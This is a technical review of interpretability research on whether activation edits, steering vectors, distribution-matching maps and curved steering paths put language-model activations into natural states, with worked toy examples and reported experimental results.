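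The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times the change that either needs alone, which is about 1.05 times at $p = 2.3$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true $p$ to be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network whose features they knew, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. But a preliminary search for directions with a high $p$ found some that didn't behave like features, so a high $p$ doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. They also acknowledge that plateaus might come from a mechanism that returns activations to the manifold rather than one that protects particular directions. Heimersheim co-wrote nearly all of this work, and the results would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced them.

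### Why SAE errors seemed unusually harmful

According to Lee and Heimersheim, Wes Gurnee reported in early 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the output much more than a random error of the same length did. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological. If the reconstructions were close to natural activations in every way that matters, the replacement should hardly have changed the output.

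Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose later layers depend mainly on 10 of the 768 dimensions. A random error would have about 1.3% of its squared length in those 10. An error of the same length spread evenly over 100 dimensions that include those 10 would have 10% there, so it could do far more damage.

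Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with errors along $x_1 - x_2$. On average, these errors disturbed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did. At layer 6 the two effects were close for SAEs with different numbers of active features, but at other layers the match varied considerably. So SAE errors no longer look unusually harmful on average in this model, though the variation between layers remains unexplained.

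This shows that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction does about as much damage as adding noise of the same length in directions where activations naturally vary, not that the reconstruction is plausible. The errors also aren't random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so a good average score could hide systematic failures on the inputs a researcher cares about.

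Some SAEs learn to preserve the model's output, either instead of the activation or in addition to it. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving along the errors of these end-to-end SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose sharply. The SAEs' reconstructions can therefore be far from the original activation and still give nearly the same output. They caution that SAEs trained only to preserve the output may do so through a different computation in the later layers.

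Giglemiani and colleagues also tested whether activations built from SAE features have plateaus. In the table above, activations whose features were matched for frequency and similarity behaved almost like natural ones when they were the target of a move. But when the move started from one of them, the final layer changed sooner than when it started from a natural activation, so an activation can pass one test of the network's response and fail another. The SAE's reconstruction error contributed little to this gap, which suggests that natural activations have some structure that the matching missed.

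Researchers who edit a single SAE feature can at least avoid adding the reconstruction error. If $f$ is the original list of feature values, $f'$ the edited list and $D$ the SAE's decoder, they can use

$$\hat h = h + D(f') - D(f)$$

If the features stay the same, this returns the original activation exactly. But the edited combination of features may still be one that the model never produces.

### A task in which the right state is known

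A response to noise can't show whether the model uses the edited value as the researcher supposes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Benjamin Shih, John Winnicki and Eric Darve tested this with a task in which every state has a known successor. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a sequence of moves and write the state after each one.

The states and moves come from two mathematical groups, each with eight elements that give different results when combined in different orders. One is the quaternion group $Q_8$, whose elements are $\pm 1$, $\pm i$, $\pm j$ and $\pm k$, with $ij = k$ but $ji = -k$. The model can find the letter by counting the moves of each kind, but to find the sign it must track their order. The other group, $D_8$, consists of the symmetries of a square and also has a hidden binary value that depends on order.

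Shih and colleagues changed the sign inside the model while leaving the written state as it was. At layer 12, they added the difference between the average activations of the two states, keeping only the part in a 16-dimensional subspace:

$$\hat h = h + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the written state, $\tilde s$ is the same state with the opposite sign, $\mu$ is the average activation for a state, and $\Pi_U$ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the subspace $U$. Suppose the written state is $k$ and the edit changes it to $-k$. If the next move is $i$, the new state should be $i(-k) = j$, with a plus sign. If the next move is $j$, the new state should be $j(-k) = -i$, with a minus sign. An edit that only pushed the model to write a plus sign would pass with the first move and fail with the second.

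| Test of the edited state | $Q_8$ | $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Next sign follows from the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| Same, after a random edit with as many dimensions | about 2% | about 2% |
| Advantage of the correct sign over the one another move would require | 57 points | 68 points |
| Follows the current move when the inserted activation's own run continued differently | 80% | 90% |

The last row comes from inserting an activation from a real run in which the next sign was different. The model mostly applied the current move instead of repeating what had followed in the other run. Similar tests in Mistral-7B gave stronger results, with 93% and 94% for the test in the first row. When the Qwen model wrote its own scratchpad, the final answer followed the edited state in 72% of the scored runs for $Q_8$ and 85% for $D_8$. These results are good evidence that the edit changes a value the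 model uses in its computation. However, the models had learned to write out every state, and ordinary language models may not store their states as cleanly.

Steering gave a less clear result. Shih and colleagues built a function vector for $Q_8$ from the average outputs of selected attention heads. Adding it gave the intended next sign in 64.3% of new examples. With only two possible signs, an edit that erased the sign would score about 50%, so 64.3% is a much weaker result than 80%. The steering change was 2.19 times as long as the edit to the state, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Steering therefore didn't directly make the same edit, although later layers might have turned it into an equivalent one.

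As noted earlier, Shih and colleagues found in experiments on ordinary word tasks that function vectors stopped working at the length of natural changes. The vectors worked at full strength, so they compared them with other vectors of the same length. In this table, a value of 1 equals the effect of copying the target run's activations at all later layers.

| Vector added, at equal length | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
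|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The prompt's own natural change, lengthened | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the task's own, so a random control alone would have made the vector look more specific to its task than it was. In Llama the effect was specific, but that doesn't mean the vector recreated a state. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again a few layers later, its task-specific effect vanished in both models, so the early layers hadn't turned it into a lasting state. The effect also didn't follow the swap when they exchanged the labels for right and wrong answers.

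These experiments don't show how often successful steering fails to recreate the model's state. They cover only one task and one layer in each model. Shih and colleagues chose that layer because steering worked well there, and they edited activations only at the last token of the prompt.

### A procedure for testing an edit

These results suggest four checks.

1. **Compare the edit with random changes of the same length and angle.** Matching length alone isn't enough. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that in Pythia models, changing an activation's direction raised the language-modelling loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing its length. For an edit that adds $v$ to $h$, let $e = h/\|h\|$. A suitable control is

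$$c = (v \cdot e)\,e + \|v - (v \cdot e)\,e\|\;u$$

where $u$ has length one and is perpendicular to $h$. Then $c$ is as long as $v$, and both turn the activation by the same angle. To give $u$ a realistic direction, take the difference between two unrelated natural activations and remove the part along $h$. For steering, add another concept's vector as a further control.

2. **Move the base towards real activations of the intended class.** Record the output at each step, and do the same for the edit. If the edit needs a much larger change than the real activations do, it probably works by a different route. If even a complete copy of a real activation has no effect, as in the word tasks, the edit can't owe its success to restoring the natural activation at that site.

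3. **Add noise to the edited activation and to natural ones.** Use equal angles, because a step of fixed length turns a long vector less. A perpendicular step of length 10 turns a vector of length 56 by about 10° but one of length 200 by only 3°, so strong steering could make an activation look stable just by lengthening it.

4. **Choose a second computation that depends on the edited value.** After changing a subject from singular to plural, check whether the model later writes "themselves" instead of "itself", as well as "are" instead of "is". It is best to include a case in which the correct use of the new value requires a different answer from the one the edit first produced, as the change of move did in the scratchpad task. In Anthropic's audits, a model that took the scenario to be real should also expect its emails to reach people, so a researcher could check whether it plans for their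 replies.

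## Training interventions to match natural activations

These checks all apply to an edit that already exists, but a researcher who learns an edit by gradient descent, as in DAS, can also train it to be plausible. The usual DAS loss rewards only the right answer, and in the toy network this pushed the edited activation well outside the circle. An additional or different loss can train the edited run to match something natural, such as a particular activation, the model's output distribution, or the distribution of activations across a class.

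### Matching a target activation

The method that matches a particular activation comes from work comparing artificial networks with brains. Neuroscientists can record a brain's activity but usually can't replace it, so they can't train on the output an edit would produce. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) used recorded activity instead. If an edit should give a variable a certain value, the edited activation should resemble one recorded when the variable really had that value. Grant called such a recording a counterfactual latent vector.

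Grant and colleagues later used the idea to keep DAS edits close to natural activations. Suppose an edit should make a singular subject plural and leave the past tense alone. The target is then the average of $m$ natural activations from past-tense sentences with plural subjects:

$$h_{CL} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i$$

The counterfactual latent (CL) loss compares the edited activation with this target, and training adds it to the usual loss with a weight $\epsilon$:

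$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}(\hat h, h_{CL}) = \frac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$$

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The second term can change the loss by at most 1, while the first can grow without limit. For an activation of length 56, an error of 10% in length alone adds about 16. The loss therefore measures almost only distance, unless the edit is very close to its target. The loss also depends on the scale of the activations, so a weight that suits one layer may be far too large for another.

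Grant and colleagues added this loss to the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca. When the loss had a small weight, IIA stayed as high as before, or perhaps rose slightly, while the earth mover's distance (EMD) between edited and natural activations fell. The fall in EMD is expected, since the loss trains for it. The lack of a drop in IIA is more informative, because it means the original edits didn't need to be so far from natural activations to work.

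The method needs natural examples with known values of the variables. The Alpaca task uses continuous values, and its dataset rarely contained an activation with the exact values an edit was meant to produce, so Grant and colleagues generated a new input for each edit. Researchers who can generate such an input could copy its whole activation instead, but they train an edit to find out which directions carry the variable.

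Using an average as the target can also favour unnatural edits, because an average can itself be atypical. In the toy network, suppose we copy along one direction from the plural activation $(4, 3)$ into the singular activation $(-3, 4)$, and choose the direction that minimises the CL loss. If the target is the plural activation itself, the best edit is $(4, 3)$. If the target is the average of the two plural activations used earlier, $(2, 4)$, the best edit is about $(3.84, 4.65)$, which lies 1.0 outside the circle. Its loss is 1.42, compared with 2.05 for the natural edit $(4, 3)$, which is still available.

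The effect is worse in the circuit with the normally silent unit. That circuit classifies the average class-A activation as class B, so training an edit to produce the answer A would conflict with training it to stay near that average.

### Comparing only the relevant directions

An average also blurs everything that the edit should leave alone, such as what the sentence is about. Grant and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the loss that compares only the coordinates assigned to the causal model's variables. With $W$ the learned change of coordinates and $D_i$ the matrix that picks out variable $i$, it is

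$$\mathcal{L}'_{CL} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(W^{-1}D_iW\hat h,\; W^{-1}D_iWh_{CL}\big)$$

During training, gradients don't flow through the target, so only the edited part moves.

The test used simulated activations, each made of 18 numbers. Two of the numbers carried features, one with two possible values and the other with five. This gave ten classes, each with correlated noise around it. The other 16 numbers were pure noise. Under the unrestricted loss, that noise alone would put a typical activation at a squared distance of about 16 from an average target. A small network learned to recognise the classes, and DAS then learned to patch one feature.

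Grant and colleagues trained each alignment on eight of the ten classes and tested it on a set that included the other two. Training DAS on outputs alone gave an EMD of 0.032 along the two features and an IIA of 0.997. Training on the restricted CL loss alone reduced the EMD to 0.007 and gave an IIA of 0.9988.

Using the restricted loss alone would be risky in a language model. The patched part of an edited activation is copied from the source, so the loss can be low even if the patch has no effect. If every activation had the same nonzero value along some direction, patching that direction would give the lowest possible loss but change nothing. The simulated data contained no such direction because every irrelevant number was noisy. A language model may have many directions along which activations barely vary, and keeping the output loss would prevent training from converging on one of them.

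Grant and colleagues also tested whether smaller distances help an alignment transfer to new classes. They chose four closely spaced classes and four widely spaced ones, trained a separate network on each group, and tested the alignment from one group on the other. Alignments trained with the CL loss transferred better than those trained with the output loss. Across 30 training runs, distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in transfer accuracy.

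An increase of 0.025 in EMD, the gap between the two losses in the first test, predicted a modest fall of less than one percentage point in IIA. The runs also used three different losses (outputs, CL, or both), and the choice of loss affects both distance and accuracy. So although distance predicted transfer in this setting, reducing it in some other way might not have the same benefit.

Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In Liu and Chen's models, edits through planted pathways often had the smaller distances, so penalising distance could even favour them.

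### Matching the output distribution

Another approach is to ask for a natural output and leave the activation unconstrained. Bao and colleagues proposed this in 2026 with CDAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, they argued that objectives which maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting. CDAS makes the same kind of patch as DAS, but its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of the patched run, $\hat p$, and the source run, $p_s$:

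$$\mathrm{JS}(\hat p, p_s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, q), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat p + p_s)$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the toy network, "are" has a probability of 92% after the plural sentence. If an edit pushed that probability above 92%, the cross-entropy would keep falling, whereas the divergence would start to rise again.

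The table compares four ways of copying along a single direction from $(4, 3)$ into $(-3, 4)$. Lower losses are better.

| Edited activation | Distance from the circle | Cross-entropy | CDAS loss | CL loss, average as target | CL loss, (4, 3) as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0 | 0.079 | 0 | 2.05 | −0.50 |
| (3.84, 4.65) | 1.03 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| (−2, 6) | 1.32 | 0.079 | 0 | 9.65 | 22.3 |
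| (1, 7) | 2.07 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 4.53 | 12.1 |

Cross-entropy ranks the activation furthest from the circle first. The CDAS loss corrects that, but it is zero for both $(4, 3)$ and $(-2, 6)$, because both give $z = 2.5$. The network computes only one of these activations. The CL loss clearly separates the two, and with the right target it ranks the natural activation first.

A coincidental match is less likely in a language model, because its output contains thousands of probabilities instead of one. At the readout, an exact match would probably determine almost everything about the activation except its length, since few other changes would leave every token's score the same. But an edit along one direction will seldom produce an exact match, and the most likely tokens dominate the loss. In earlier layers, even an exact match constrains the activation less, because the remaining layers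 can turn many different activations into the same output.

Grant gives an example from model stitching, in which a learned map turns one network's activations into replacements for another's. The networks had to read between 1 and 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. Grant trained the map only on the receiving network's outputs. That network was nearly perfectly accurate even when the replacements could vary along only two dimensions, out of the 128 in each activation. One adequate activation for each response is enough, so the map doesn't have to reproduce the other ways in which the receiving network's own activations vary. Grant also cites work in which stitching succeeded between networks trained on notably different tasks.

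The original experiment with the CL loss shows why it can help to match activations as well as outputs. Grant aligned two networks and treated one like a brain whose activations could be recorded but not edited during training. Alignments trained only on the other network's outputs did poorly when Grant then edited the "brain" network. Adding the CL loss gave higher accuracy on these edits than matching outputs alone or activations alone. However, Grant selected the training step with the highest accuracy on these same edits, which would be impossible if the network really could not be edited.

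### Moving one class onto another

The CL and CDAS losses score each edited activation separately, so they can't guarantee that the edited activations as a group vary as natural ones do. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) instead looked for one function that moves a whole class of activations. They considered affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector.

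Their first result concerns maps that give the edited class the same mean as the target class. Among these, the one that changes activations least, by average squared distance, adds the difference between the two means. This is ordinary mean-difference steering at $\lambda = 1$. If the map must match the covariance as well, the solution is

$$\hat h = \mu' + A(h - \mu), \qquad A = \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma'\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

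where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the original class, and $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$ are those of the target class. With one number per activation, $A$ is just the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma'/\sigma$. The map moves the centre of the class and then stretches or shrinks the class around it.

When both classes are Gaussian, this map is also the optimal transport map between them, meaning that it turns one distribution into the other while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) concludes that adding a mean difference is optimal for steering if the two classes have equal covariances, but that the full affine map is necessary if their covariances differ.

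Like Mahalanobis distance, the formula uses an inverse covariance matrix, so it needs many samples. The map also makes the squared Fréchet distance zero on the activations used to fit it, because that distance depends only on means and covariances. A low Fréchet distance therefore isn't evidence that the edited activations are natural, and the researcher has to use another measure.

### Concept erasure and counterfactuals

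Real classes may not be Gaussian, so matching two statistics can leave edited activations where the target class has none. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) matches the whole distribution and connects the problem to concept erasure, which means removing the information in activations that identifies their class.

With one number per activation, the method replaces each value with its percentile within its own class and converts the percentile into a value from a standard normal distribution. Let $F_i(x)$ be the share of class $i$ that lies below $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the same function for the standard normal. The erased value is

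$$f_i(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_i(x)\big)$$

Both classes now have the same distribution, so the erased value contains no information about the class. Running the other class's function backwards gives a counterfactual:

$$x_{j \leftarrow i} = f_j^{-1}\big(f_i(x)\big) = F_j^{-1}\big(F_i(x)\big)$$

An activation and its counterfactual share the same erased value, and this is the sense in which Saillenfest calls erasure and counterfactual mapping dual.

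For example, suppose singular activations are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Half the plural activations are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and the other half between 11 and 19. The singular mean is 2, the plural mean is 12.75, and the plural standard deviation is 2.41 times the singular one.

| Singular activation | Percentile | Erased value | Add the mean difference | Affine map | MUtE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
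| 0.4 | 10th | −1.28 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 25th | −0.67 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 50th | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 75th | 0.67 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| 3.6 | 90th | 1.28 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 17.4 |

Adding the mean difference never produces a value below 10.75, so it misses the range where plural activations are most common. The affine map produces the right mean and spread, but it sends about a fifth of the singular activations below 10, where no plural activations occur. MUtE reproduces the plural distribution exactly.

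The erased values have a standard normal distribution, which there is no reason to expect from the network, so they are not suitable replacements for its activations. Linear erasure has a similar problem. If the two classes are equally common, the best affine erasure in this example sends every activation to the overall mean of 7.4, in the empty gap between the classes. A researcher who wants to know what the model does with plural activations should therefore use the counterfactual.

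For activations with hundreds of dimensions, MUtE rotates all the activations in the same way, applies the one-number procedure to each coordinate, separately for each class, and repeats. Saillenfest used 70 to 150 rounds for erasure, stopping when a classifier trained on the erased values could do no better than always guessing the most common class. Every step is reversible, so running the same rounds backwards gives the counterfactual.

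Which functions to apply depends on the activation's class. If a classifier predicts the class, any activations it misclassifies move in roughly the opposite of the intended direction. This matters less when testing a network, since the researcher usually knows whether the base sentence is singular.

### What the edits did to text

Saillenfest tested the counterfactuals on 628 short biographies. An encoder turned each biography into a single vector, the edit changed the vector from male to female or the reverse, and a decoder turned the result back into text. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the word sequences in the decoded text overlap with those in a comparison text made by swapping gendered words by rule.

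| Vector given to the decoder | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the swapped text itself | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean difference added | 46% | 61.0 |
| Affine map | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

Saillenfest says the mean difference and the affine map get higher BLEU scores because they leave the text nearly unchanged. That is partly right, since the affine map's version of one man's biography begins "He received her BA". But the vector in the first row scores well on both measures, so the change of gender doesn't explain MUtE's low overlap. In the same biography, MUtE changed every pronoun correctly, but it also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented a university in Pennsylvania.

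The linear approximation changed gendered words even more often than MUtE did. A linear map generally can't reproduce a whole distribution, so changing the gender doesn't seem to have depended on matching the distributions exactly.

The counterfactuals were more useful as extra training data. Saillenfest trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from a biography and measured how much their true positive rates differed between men and women. Adding MUtE counterfactuals reduced this gap from 0.171 to 0.099, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.6%. The affine map reduced the gap by the same amount but lowered accuracy to 73.3%.

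None of these experiments inserted an edited activation into a running language model. They therefore provide no evidence about whether later layers would process the MUtE counterfactuals as they do natural activations, or whether the edits would activate hidden pathways.

### A perfect match can still pair the wrong activations

The misplaced college points to a general weakness of matching distributions. In the one-number example, we could reverse the order and send the 10th percentile of the singular class to the 90th percentile of the plural class:

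$$x_{j \leftarrow i} = F_j^{-1}\big(1 - F_i(x)\big)$$

The edited activations would again have exactly the plural distribution, so this map would get a perfect score on every measure that compares sets of activations. But it would send 0.4 to 17.4 instead of 10.2. If the order within each class reflected the sentence's formality, for example, the edit would turn formal singular sentences into informal plural ones.

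Matching the distribution therefore only partly meets the class standard. It ensures that the edited activations are typical of plural subjects, but not that each one corresponds to an otherwise similar sentence. Saillenfest acknowledges that infinitely many maps satisfy the conditions, and narrows the choice by moving activations roughly along the difference between the class centres. Singh and colleagues choose the map that changes activations least. Both choices assume that the right counterfactual is nearby in activation space, which is plausible for simple features but has to be tested. A direct test would take pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, edit the activation of one sentence in each pair, and measure its distance from the activation of the other.

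*MidSteer* (2026) gives up the full match and instead uses an affine map that switches a concept while minimising changes outside the subspace that carries it. This is closer to what a researcher needs when only grammatical number should change, but it depends on having found the right subspace. *DiMaS* (2026) extends distribution matching to vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions.

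All of these maps specify where an activation should end up, but not which activations along the way are natural. In the example, applying only half of the MUtE change moves the singular activation 2 to 6.5, where neither class has any activations. To choose an intermediate strength safely, we need some description of where natural activations lie between the classes.

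## Steering along a fitted surface

One way to get such a description is to fit a curve or surface to natural activations. Researchers can then steer along it. This method is easiest for properties whose values have a known order, such as the day of the week.

### Why a straight line leaves the circle

When Llama 3.1 8B works out which day comes four days after Monday, its average activations for the seven possible answers form a rough circle in calendar order. On a circle of radius $R$, the midpoint of a straight line between two days that are $k$ days apart lies at a distance of

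$$R\cos\left(\frac{\pi k}{7}\right)$$

from the centre. This is $0.90R$ for neighbouring days but only $0.22R$ for Monday and Thursday. Halfway between those two, straight-line steering puts the activation near the middle of the circle, where no weekday question would put it.

As described earlier, steering in a straight line also makes probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. This may happen because each day's activation has a component that the other days lack, in addition to its position on the circle. The circle alone doesn't explain the jumps, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday still points towards Tuesday and Wednesday. Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's average, and that a day's own average scores $a + b$, with $a$ from the circle and $b$ from the separate component. At the midpoint, Monday and Thursday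 each score $0.05a + 0.5b$, while Tuesday and Wednesday each score $0.20a$. If $b$ is more than about $0.3a$, Monday and Thursday score higher and the model skips the days in between.

### Two fitted curves

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve to activations and another to output distributions. For the activation curve, they took activations at layer 28 and the last token of the prompt, and used PCA to reduce them from 4,096 dimensions to 64. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer, and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes through each average (centroid). The curve is closed for weekdays and months, and open for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

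For the output curve, they averaged the model's probabilities for each answer, with one extra entry for all unrelated tokens, and took square roots. Since probabilities sum to 1, the resulting vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. The ordinary distance between two of them, divided by $\sqrt2$, is the Hellinger distance between the distributions. The second spline runs through these points and stays on the sphere, so squaring the entries of any point on it gives a valid distribution.

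Let $s(u)$ be the point on the activation curve at coordinate $u$, which is an angle for weekdays and months and a place in the order for letters and ages. The two ways of steering from centroid $h_0$ to centroid $h_1$ are

$$\pi_{lin}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_m(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the coordinates of the two centroids. Straight-line steering averages the activations, and manifold steering averages the coordinates and looks up the activation there.

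To score how natural the outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output distribution $\gamma(t)$ was from the nearest distribution on the output curve $\mathcal{M}_y$:

$$E(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}_y}\Big(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{\gamma_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt$$

They call this the output energy. The sum inside the logarithm is 1 when two distributions are identical, so a path that stays on the output curve has zero energy. An edit that changes nothing would also score well, as it would on distances to natural activations in general. The energy is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the edit reached its target.

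They steered between up to 50 pairs of values per task, using 16 prompts and 50 points on each path. The table also shows how distances in activation space, measured along the curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
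| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the high correlations as evidence that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. But much of the agreement follows from the values being in the same order on both curves. The distance from age 20 to age 60, for example, is the sum of 40 steps on either curve. For curves with 91 values, the correlation would still be about 0.98 if the step lengths varied independently with a standard deviation of half their average. The low correlations for straight lines are more informative, since they show how strongly the activation curve bends.

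Steering along the curve reduced the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Each energy is a sum over the 50 points, so for weekdays the typical departure at a single point was small with both methods. The overlap (the sum inside the logarithm) was about 99% along the curve and 98% along the straight line for weekdays, and about 90% and 76% for ages.

### Starting from natural outputs

In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and could change only the first 32 of the 64 components. They measured how closely each resulting path followed the activation curve using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match. The optimised paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and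 0.42.

This is better evidence than the distance correlations, because the search received only the desired outputs and the endpoints. But for every task except weekdays, the researchers added a small penalty on unusual activation lengths to stop the search from taking a shortcut through very long activations. Natural outputs alone evidently don't guarantee natural activations. The penalty may also have helped to bend the path, since activations along a straight line across a circle get shorter toward the middle.

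The approach also worked on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model the words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring points. They then fitted a two-dimensional surface to the activations. Steering along one coordinate of the surface changed the model's position in one direction of the grid and barely affected it in the other.

They ran a further test on a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly uphill, but steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.996 between activation and output distances, but this is weak evidence because the researchers computed the "output" distribution over positions from the activation's distance to points on the fitted curve.

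### Is the curve responsible?

The two steering methods differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in their path. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the entire activation when steering along the straight line. When steering along the curve, they replaced only the part in the 64 components and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation. Some of the extra energy could therefore come from discarding information about the prompt.

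*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) limited both methods to 64 components and used the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It also tested a third method, which learns its distances from the model's outputs and replaces the whole activation. The paper's energies aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Measure and method | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
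|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline through centroids | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned distances | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of the target, line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Final probability of the target, learned distances | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

When both paths had the same restriction, the spline had almost no advantage over the straight line. But neither edit moved the model far: on weekdays, the target day had a probability of only 5% at the end of the path. The comparison is therefore little evidence about which route is better once steering works. It remains unclear how much of Wurgaft and colleagues' improvement came from the shape of the path. To find out, someone would have to test both paths in a setting where the edits reach their targets, first replacing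 the whole activation and then only the 64 components.

### Learning distances without labels

The spline method requires knowing each prompt's answer and whether the values form a line or a loop. The third method, from Oozeer and colleagues, uses a trained geometry-aware autoencoder and requires only a list of relevant tokens, such as the names of the seven days. The encoder $\varphi$ maps each activation to a short list of numbers, and training makes the distance between two encodings match the Hellinger distance between the model's corresponding outputs.

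To steer, the method places 50 points between two activations and adjusts them to minimise the length

$$L = \sum_k \sqrt{\|J(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\|^2 + \epsilon\|\Delta_k\|^2}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the step from point $\pi_k$ to the next, and $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the encoding changes with the activation. The second term adds a small penalty for moving in directions that don't change the encoding. The total penalty for a long step is small if the step hardly changes the predicted output.

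The learned paths had much lower energy than the alternatives on weekdays and months but higher energy on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines did better on these larger tasks mostly because they barely steered the model. Another likely reason is that the shortest route between two output distributions need not pass through the values between them. If the model is nearly certain of each answer, the distribution for age 36 overlaps about as little with the one for 40 as with the one for 91, so the shortest route may blend 36 directly into 91. Along the learned path, the model gave only 14% of the expected intermediate ages, compared with 95% along the spline, which had been given the order of the ages.

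It is also unclear whether learning the distances produced the gains on weekdays. Versions of the autoencoder limited to 64 components had almost no effect on the model, and Oozeer and colleagues didn't test a straight line that replaced the whole activation. They did calculate the exact rates of change for weekdays, using the model's later layers instead of the encoder. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may be an excellent approximation, but the paths would also agree this closely if both had stayed near the same initial line.

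### Changing a mean without changing the spread

A numerical task makes the side effects of steering in a straight line easier to measure. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations formed a curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100.

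The researchers then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. When straight-line steering brought the predicted mean to 500, the predictions had spread much more widely than intended. Steering along a spline through the averages changed the mean while keeping the spread close to its original value.

Averaging log-probabilities doesn't always widen the distribution. If two normal distributions have the same spread, averaging their log-probabilities gives another normal distribution with that spread, centred halfway between them. So a straight line at the readout would work for a model whose output distributions were exactly normal with equal spread. But if the model's log-probabilities level off far from the mean, averaging them lowers the peak relative to the tails and widens the distribution.

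Classifiers trained on the activations identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. So a linear classifier can identify a property accurately even when moving along one direction changes something else. Sarfati and colleagues also tried to build a curved path from the classifiers' directions, but it kept the spread constant only for means between about 300 and 500.

In another of their experiments, the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover, so the model does produce broad distributions on its own when the evidence changes. A broad prediction at 500 is still wrong for an edit meant to change only the mean, but it doesn't by itself show that the model never enters such a state naturally.

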